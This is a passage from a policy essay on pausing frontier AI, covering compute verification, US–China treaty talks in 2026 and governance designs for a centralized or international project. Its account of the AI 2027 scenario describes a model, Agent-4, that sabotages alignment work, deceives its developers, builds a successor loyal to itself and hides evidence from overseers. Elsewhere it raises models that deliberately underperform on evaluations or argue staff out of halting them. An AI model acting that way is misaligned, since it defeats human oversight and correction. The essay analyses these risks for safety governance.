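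How small a site the inspectors must find depends on how strict the limit is. The following figures are rough. They assume chips like Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, running at 40% of their top speed, and about 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip including cooling:

| Chips at one site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
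| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A stricter limit on computation is safer in theory, but enforcing it requires a much more intrusive search. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see it being built, while a site with 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors can more or less ignore such a warehouse if the limit is 10²⁶ operations, but if it is 10²⁴, a single hidden one could break the treaty in a month. This is why the draft treaty requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

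### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has found all the chips still has to find out what they run. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one method. At random moments, a chip saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The developer keeps a record of how it trained that model. An inspector later picks some of the fingerprints, repeats small parts of the training from the developer's record and checks that the results match.

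Random checks catch large violations fairly easily. Suppose a developer secretly spends a tenth of its chip time on a forbidden model, and each check looks at one randomly chosen slice of that time. The chance of catching the developer is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

where k is the number of checks. It is 88% after 20 checks and 99% after 44. The sum covers only chips that the inspectors know about, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. A state that owns the building and employs the engineers has every opportunity to try.

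*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers of verification, all of which would have to fail for a violation to go undetected. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three rely on people, as whistleblower programmes do. If each layer missed a violation 30% of the time and the misses were independent, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand times, compared with about once in 37 for three layers. The 30% figure is invented, and a competent intelligence service would try to defeat several layers at once, but the calculation shows why redundancy is worth having.

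The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it reveals | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Usable now |
| Sales records and counts on site | Number of declared chips | Usable now, weak against smuggling |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Usable now if the state can't punish the witnesses |
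| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs testing at full scale |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether chips are training a large model | Needs development |
| Security features inside chips | What the chip has run | Needs development, then new or modified chips |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but found in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. They also want guardrails, because equipment that monitors all the world's AI chips would give great power to whoever ran it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures and work out joint guidelines for rapid capability growth.

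A joint pause on the largest training runs could begin with existing methods if both governments allowed inspectors in. It would be crude, and neither side could be sure that the other had no small hidden sites. A pause of several years needs the equipment listed in the lower half of the table.

### Penalties and restarting

PauseAI thinks economic sanctions might be enough to punish a country that breaks the treaty, with military intervention in extreme cases. The draft treaty permits a range of responses, up to disabling or destroying AI infrastructure. Such threats might deter a small state. Between the United States and China, a threat to bomb a data centre would be hard to believe and very dangerous if believed. The main penalty for either country would be that the other resumes AI development.

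How well that works depends on about how much progress a cheater can make before the other side notices and responds. If China is seven months behind and cheats for four months at the frontier's old pace, it is still three months behind when inspectors catch it. The American lead therefore lets Washington accept somewhat imperfect inspection. Beijing has at least as much reason to insist on good verification, because four months of American cheating would widen its gap from seven months to eleven. The American lead would not be enough if automated research tripled China's pace while it cheated. Four months of secret work would then produce twelve months of progress and put China five months ahead.

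The terms for restarting are the least developed part of most proposals. PauseAI would wait until it is possible to build provably safe AI, and the draft treaty would wait until development can proceed without the catastrophic risks. Neither proposal includes a test for whether its condition has been met. If both governments must agree to restart, either can prolong the pause indefinitely, but if either can restart alone after giving notice, the pause lasts only as long as the more impatient government wants. A fixed term that both sides must renew, with a published list of safety results that would end the pause early, seems a reasonable compromise. The agreement would also need to limit how fast each side resumes development.

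### Why a pause on automated research is harder to verify

A large training run keeps tens of thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, but research can be done in much smaller experiments. Ten thousand experiments of 10²⁰ operations each add up to the draft treaty's upper limit, although each is far too small to need monitoring. Many of the results are ideas, which people can remember and take elsewhere. As PauseAI concedes, hardware is easier to trace than software.

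AI agents make a pause harder to verify. The chips do the same kind of work and use the same amount of power whether an agent is writing code for a bank or for the next frontier model. A monitoring device might be able to tell training from ordinary use, since training usually sends much more data between chips, but it couldn't tell one user's purpose from another's. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from ordinary use than other training, because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does for customers.

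Someone has to read AI agents' logs to know whether the agents are doing AI research. An embedded evaluator can do this within one country. If the United States and China inspected each other, a Chinese inspector would read OpenAI's logs or an American would read DeepSeek's, and both governments would call that espionage. Inspectors could instead come from a third country, or a program that both governments had examined could scan the logs and report only violations. Neither arrangement exists for frontier developers.

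The draft treaty would make some research illegal, including work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would use several kinds of verification to enforce the ban. The ban might work against large companies, which would need many people to keep quiet about any violation, but whistleblower programmes are much weaker against a small state laboratory with carefully chosen staff.

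An easier rule would limit the total compute each side uses for anything except serving customers, similar to Lifland's proposal for American companies. This would slow research without stopping it, and inspectors would have a quantity to check. A joint agreement that covered only large training runs would leave out the research that makes the threshold dangerous.

### What the governments had agreed by December 2026

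Trump visited Beijing in May. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with giving the two countries a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI, and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Before the two sides met again in Washington in September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development.

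*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit between the United States and China ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official versions, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Lawyers drafting a treaty would have to agree on one term and define it.

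Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). None of this limits which AI systems anyone may train. The alert channel could still be useful for a later pause, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident to use it.

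The October post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks begin by defining major risks and serious loss of control. The talks would then set rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A verification regime would need rules like these. In late November, Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, a Chinese news site, suggested a further topic: what developers must do before they release a system.

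Chinese officials have spoken more favorably of joint safety work than of anything that looks like an exclusive western group. Asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", China News Service reported. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, could easily look like one of those circles. In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

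In Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up less by taking his position, since a follower gains more from a general slowdown than a leader does. He has also only made a statement, and China has not publicly offered to admit inspectors. Still, the United States was more openly opposed than China, which weakens the claim that Beijing makes a joint pause impossible.

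Britain wants to try a wider forum. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to back the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The plan needs the support of the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). In September, an American official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

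### A joint pause compared with consolidation at home

The two routes fail in different ways:

| | American national project | US–China agreement between separate developers |
|---|---|---|
| How soon it could start | After a merger or an act of Congress | A crude version once both leaders agree, a reliable one after more work on verification |
| How long the stop could last | Until China catches up | As long as both governments still want it and can check on each other |
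| What happens if China carries on | It breaks no promise, and it closes the gap | It gains what it can do before inspectors notice |

Neither an agreement between the two governments nor a merger of the AI companies looks likely to happen quickly. The governments took from May to September to agree on an incident channel, and automated research may be only months away. A frightened leader could move much faster on an agreement. The nuclear powers began their test moratorium in 1958 while they still disagreed about inspection. But even a frightened president would struggle to speed up a merger of trillion-dollar companies.

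A pause is clearly more durable under an agreement between the United States and China than under a single national project. Gan's model showed that an agreement gets harder to keep as chips accumulate, but a national project's pause has a fixed limit from the first day. The best argument for merging the American companies is that none of them could then secretly continue. But a merger wouldn't prevent cheating abroad, and cheating by an American company was never the main obstacle to a long pause.

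The routes can also be combined. If the United States and China each had a single national project, each government would control its own developer directly. Neither would have to worry that a private company might ignore the deal, and inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. There would be only one relationship to manage, compared with 28 if eight separate developers each had to trust all the others.

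However, a national project is likely to be secret and probably close to the military, so inspectors would be asking to enter something like a weapons laboratory. Staff under secrecy laws make poor whistleblowers, which weakens the layers of verification that are ready now. The other country may also see the merger itself as preparation to race ahead. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act is running out. A national project that pooled all the American chips would shorten that time.

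Two projects would also add less than their proponents claim. Each government can already pass a law that binds all its developers and then negotiate on their behalf, which reduces the 28 relationships to one without any merger. Direct control would help a government that couldn't enforce its laws on its companies, but neither government is obviously in that position. PauseAI opposes putting development into a single organisation and would have countries discuss a joint project only after they had paused together and were no longer racing.

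## Whether a single project would choose to pause

Merging developers, or binding them by treaty, makes a long pause possible but does not ensure that one happens. In a single project, a few people would decide whether to pause. No such project exists for AI yet, so the evidence on what they would do comes from written scenarios, exercises in which people play the decision-makers, and proposed rules for running a project.

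### Two endings from one committee

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over nearly all of its research. In September 2027, its safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Copies of the model get better at some alignment tasks when the team adds random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception. None of this is proof, and the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

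A whistleblower leaks a memo about the evidence to the New York Times. The White House sets up a committee of company leaders and officials to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to carry on in the other. The evidence and the lead over China are the same in both endings, so the outcome depends on two members' votes.

When the committee carries on, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and people eventually lose control. Before then, China falls three months behind, and its leader, who has seen evidence of misalignment himself, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. OpenBrain could pause for longer with a three-month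 lead than with a two-month one, but its leaders have become less interested in pausing.

In the other ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then builds a more transparent model, Safer-1. This is a slowdown rather than a pause, because Safer-1 still speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. The vote to slow down delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028.

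OpenBrain still has American rivals when it decides to slow down, because the merger comes only after that vote. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. According to *AI 2027*, this raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%.

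The merged project is less cautious. In February 2028, its AI gives the President three options: hold back, race, or make a deal with China. He chooses to race. Two months later, some people beg for more time before the project moves on to systems that nobody can understand, but it continues because DeepCent is close behind. This ending turns out better mainly because the alignment work has succeeded by then. The merger restores the lead that OpenBrain lost by slowing down, but the project doesn't use it to stop again.

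### What scenarios and exercises can show

The two 6–4 votes aren't evidence of how likely a real committee would be to slow down, because the writers chose both results. They wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation of their story. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They think the committee is right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in the slowdown ending and have said it isn't a recommendation.

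CFG, a European think tank, says its own five scenarios clarify how assumptions lead to policy problems and don't predict a single outcome. By that standard, *AI 2027* is useful for showing what a decision to slow down might depend on. In the scenario, the committee acts on ambiguous evidence and faces public pressure only because somebody leaked a memo. Without the leak, the vote might have gone the other way, or there might not have been a committee.

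The story could be very different if OpenBrain had a smaller lead. In the original scenario, its American rivals trail by three to nine months. By early 2026, real companies seemed more closely matched, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind. The committee could then pause for a month at most before an American rival overtook OpenBrain, which would strengthen the case for merging the companies first.

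About 25 tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2027*. In such an exercise, people play governments and companies and respond to events. The players can surprise the person who designed it, which is an advantage over a written story. But they don't lose a real company or election by pausing, and the organisers decide how clear the evidence of danger is. The samples are also small. If the leading project paused in about half of 25 games, the true rate for similar players could be from about 30% to 70%, and the rate for real presidents might be different.

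### Rules that require approval to continue

For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how the US government could make a single project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should create one. She writes that the leaders of such a project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep open the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI.

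She proposes seven safety features:

- fast reporting of dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who raise concerns
- rules for pausing
- a board with legal authority over the project
- internal audits and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomacy
- research into verifying international agreements
- limits on what AI systems may do in AI research

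The most important rule for a pause is that the project may not continue without the board's approval. Before each new stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough. The stages include pretraining a model, later training, using the model internally and giving it access to more systems, so the rule would cover internal research. The teams would have to show that continuing is safe enough, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

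A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the fraction, but a two-thirds rule would have changed the race ending of *AI 2027*, because six votes out of ten are not enough. The next table shows how much such a rule might matter. It assumes a board of ten whose members decide independently:

| Chance that each member votes to continue | Chance the project continues if six votes are enough | Chance it continues if it needs seven |
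|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 38% |
| 80% | 97% | 88% |

The stricter rule matters a great deal on a divided board but much less on one that wants to continue. Real members would hear the same briefings and influence each other, so a board might be more united than these figures suggest. Whoever appoints the members therefore strongly influences whether the project ever stops.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian experts on AI's catastrophic risks, and suggests appointing them the way the United States fills two nuclear safety bodies. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. On the body that oversees nuclear weapons facilities, no more than three of the five members may come from one party. A similar limit would keep a president from filling the board entirely with loyalists, but a president whose party controlled the Senate could still choose a majority that favoured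 speed.

Safety cases take time, so the design also includes an emergency stop. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. One designated colleague would carry out the order and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it. The employee who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the internal safety teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours. The president could also order an immediate halt.

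Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. Staff could instead ask for a halt and wait for a quick review, but that might be too slow if a system was about to escape. Her preference for letting staff halt before a review seems right, since an hour lost to a false alarm does little harm and an escape might be irreversible.

She suggests that resuming training after a pause should also need a supermajority. With a two-thirds rule, four members out of ten could keep the project stopped. This would make a pause hard to abandon under pressure, though the same four could keep postponing the restart for bad reasons, as Bostrom feared.

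### Where to put the threshold

A single project could set one list of thresholds for everyone working at the frontier. When separate companies write their own, the one with the weakest rules can gain an advantage, and the others may then relax theirs. Hastings-Woodhouse calls avoiding this problem a key advantage of a government project. But a law could also set common thresholds for separate American companies, and foreign rivals would remain either way. She warns that if the tests were inconclusive, fear of those rivals might lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

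Nobody yet knows how to write the list. In 2025, many company tests measured abilities far below the catastrophic level, such as whether a model could supply information as useful as existing sources on weapons. Passing such a test is reassuring, but failing it doesn't show that the model is dangerous enough to justify a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop "limit evals", tests of whether a model could actually do large-scale harm, for example by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon from beginning to end. These tests would be expensive, and a model that recognised them might deliberately do badly.

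The project would also need a lower threshold for reporting, so that its leaders had warning before they had to stop. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

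A threshold can also limit the estimated risk instead of naming a capability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. An AI project would have to consider how small risks add up. Suppose the board allows a 1% chance of catastrophe at each stage, and the project takes ten models through four stages each:

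total risk = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If the board allows a 0.1% risk at each stage, the total risk is about 4%. Forecasters disagree so widely about AI catastrophes that nobody could reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. The board could set the 0.1% limit and still approve the same steps if its risk team made more optimistic guesses.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can make a sound safety case for it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. In her design, clear evidence that the science of testing can't mature in time should be enough to trigger a stop. This rule is sensible because under it developers can't use ignorance about a model's safety as a reason to continue.

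The rule would also be very demanding in practice. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress it expects from automated research, looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. If so, a new project would have little time to develop its tests and might have to stop almost as soon as it began. The officials who had just persuaded a president to create the project would find it hard to recommend stopping.

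### Who could stop an international project

An international project might have a more cautious purpose than a national one. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a "CERN for AI" as a civilian effort to develop AI securely, safely and in the global interest. Its members would still need rules for deciding when safety required a pause.

The most detailed rules are in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a work-in-progress note with a draft treaty. It is more favourable to a single project than Davidson and Hadshar were, though it concerns a coalition of democracies rather than the United States alone. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which several countries set up to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries,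 including China, could join later.

Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, partly because being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. The project's members would need its permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to let inspectors verify that they weren't giving such a model the ability to automate AI research. With the chips and efficiency assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would take more than nine months to reach that limit.

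Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later members and countries in good standing the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, which it could reach with the votes of all the other founders, for a total of 67%. It could also block any major decision by itself.

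The treaty's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to start or stop training one. The United States could therefore continue training over the objections of every other member, unless the project's safety policy required a stop. That policy would need two-thirds of the votes, so the other members' best chance to secure a pause would be while negotiating it, well before the danger arrived. They should also insist that "deploy" covers internal use. Otherwise they would have no veto over using a new model to build its successor.

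Companies could buy some of the remaining 23% of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States' 52% would become 67.5% of the vote (52 out of 77), enough to make major decisions alone. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the treaty text omits this safeguard. Under that rule, any four of the nine founders could block a major decision, whatever their shares.

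Each founding government would also be able to stop the project without a vote, using kill switches in the data centres. New Zealand could in principle halt work that the United States wanted to continue. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, so a small founder could protest but not pause the project.

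A stricter design would ban frontier development everywhere except in one closely monitored project. Nobody could lawfully overtake that project while it was paused, so it could pause for as long as the ban held. But its leaders alone would decide whether to pause. If they misjudged the danger, no second developer could show them a safer method, and enforcing the ban would protect the project despite its mistake.

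AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since recommended something quite different in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries stay separate and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), move "slowly and safely towards superintelligence instead of racing each other in secrecy". In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains that both governments raise a common limit on capability at the same time. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people.

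Decisions can be hard to reach under this plan too. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace such contests with a procedure. A member of the AI 2040 team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be much better than what exists now.

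The four arrangements give different people the power to stop:

| Arrangement | Who approves continuing | Who can force an immediate stop |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s committee | A majority of company leaders and officials | A majority of the committee |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | A supermajority of an expert board | Any technical employee, for a short time, or the president |
| Forethought's international project | The United States alone for training, two-thirds of the votes for deployment | Any founding government, with a kill switch |
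| *AI 2040*'s agreement | Governments, through bargaining | The United States or China, by destroying the other's compute |

In the last arrangement, each government can cripple the other's AI industry, but only by accepting the same in return. Nuclear deterrence is similar, but according to the critique, radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI emergency might be a disagreement among experts. The threat may keep both sides from openly breaking the agreement, but it is a poor way to order a pause as a precaution.

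### What would push a project to continue

A government that creates a project to beat a rival will tend to choose leaders who want to win. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an American project to aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries do. She asks its leaders to stay ready to abandon that aim, which is a lot to ask of people hired to achieve it. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany, its original rival, was out of the race. If the project's written purpose were to build AI only when it is safe, as Brundage's definition implies, people who wanted to stop could at least appeal to that purpose.

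Members of Forethought's project would also have a financial reason not to pause. They would invest in the project and earn a share of the profits, so the countries with the most votes would lose the most income from a pause. Congress or the founding governments could make a pause less painful by setting aside money in advance to keep paying staff and suppliers.

Political deadlines are less predictable. By March 2028 in *AI 2027*, most American voters want AI to stop, and the Vice President campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain builds superintelligence the next month anyway. Voters can reward a promise to be careful without changing what the project does, especially if they can't see what it is doing.

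Secrecy makes it harder for a warning to reach anyone who would act on it. American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer who suspects that a model is deceiving its developers may not be able to prove such a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also proposes a panel to resolve technical disputes, where worried employees could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case.

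A project without competitors also has fewer people to find its mistakes. In the slowdown ending, the outside researchers increase OpenBrain's alignment expertise fivefold and reduce groupthink. *AI 2040* would have companies publish nearly everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo told Axios. A single project could also invite critics in, but it could later send them away unless a law gave them a right to be there.

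The project's own AI is a newer source of pressure. In the fictional race ending, the system keeps the committee from seeing any evidence that would lead it to stop, and supplies plenty that encourages trust. A board that relied on AI to prepare its safety cases would be exposed to the same danger. This danger is a good reason to settle the threshold early, and to let people stop the project without first consulting the system they are worried about.

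A secure lead would remove the best excuse for continuing, which is that a rival might catch up. *AI 2040* estimates that under its plan, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Leaders who believed those estimates could not use that excuse to refuse a pause of a year or two. But in *AI 2027*, the leaders who refused to pause were ahead and wanted to stay ahead. A lead therefore makes a project more willing to stop only if its leaders see it as time they can use for a pause.

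### Whoever can stop development also controls it

A body strong enough to stop the only frontier project is probably strong enough to decide what the project's AI is for. In *AI 2027*, the merged OpenBrain answers to five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back, partly because they don't trust one another and partly because the researchers can read the AI's reasoning and might notice secret instructions.

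The committee also adopts two rules against a coup. All members must approve changes to the AI's goals, and each can read everyone else's conversations with it. These rules make it hard for one member to betray the others, but they don't protect the public from the committee as a whole. If the members agreed on a plan that suited them, outsiders would have little power to object.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to separate the power to stop from the power to direct. Her board could halt training or internal use, but it would have no say in how the government used AI for strategic purposes. A board that can only refuse is less dangerous than one that can also give orders. She admits that the separation is imperfect, since fear of falling behind an adversary can affect how much risk a board member accepts. A board could also demand favours in return for its approval. She leaves the wider problem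 of concentrated power out of her report.

Forethought relies on rivalry between countries. Its draft would forbid making the AI loyal to any one country or person and split the encrypted weights among the founders. Under one method it mentions, a set number of founders would have to combine their parts to recover the model. That guards against theft by a single member, but whoever controls the computers running the model has all of it. With half the compute and 52% of the votes, the United States would have far more control than a partner in an ordinary coalition.

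Forethought's note tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, though the writer has become more hesitant about the idea since the first draft. This is partly because the writer increasingly believes that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve alignment. If they do, a monopoly would still bring the danger of concentrated power, but there would be little need for the pause it was supposed to provide.

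Keeping the companies separate doesn't remove the problem either. *AI 2040* aims for the companies to reach comparable capability, partly so that no single group dominates, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But the plan's monitoring would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AI to do. The critique compares this to letting the government read every file on everyone's computer. It adds that the plan has elaborate measures to keep the two countries from leaving the agreement, but few to make either respect its own citizens' privacy.

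The plan's defenders reply that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. They have a point about a single project, because its managers could watch users just as easily and would face no competitor that promised more privacy. A government that wants the power to pause AI has to accept some concentration of control. It can limit the danger by giving many people the power to stop the AI without letting any of them direct it alone.
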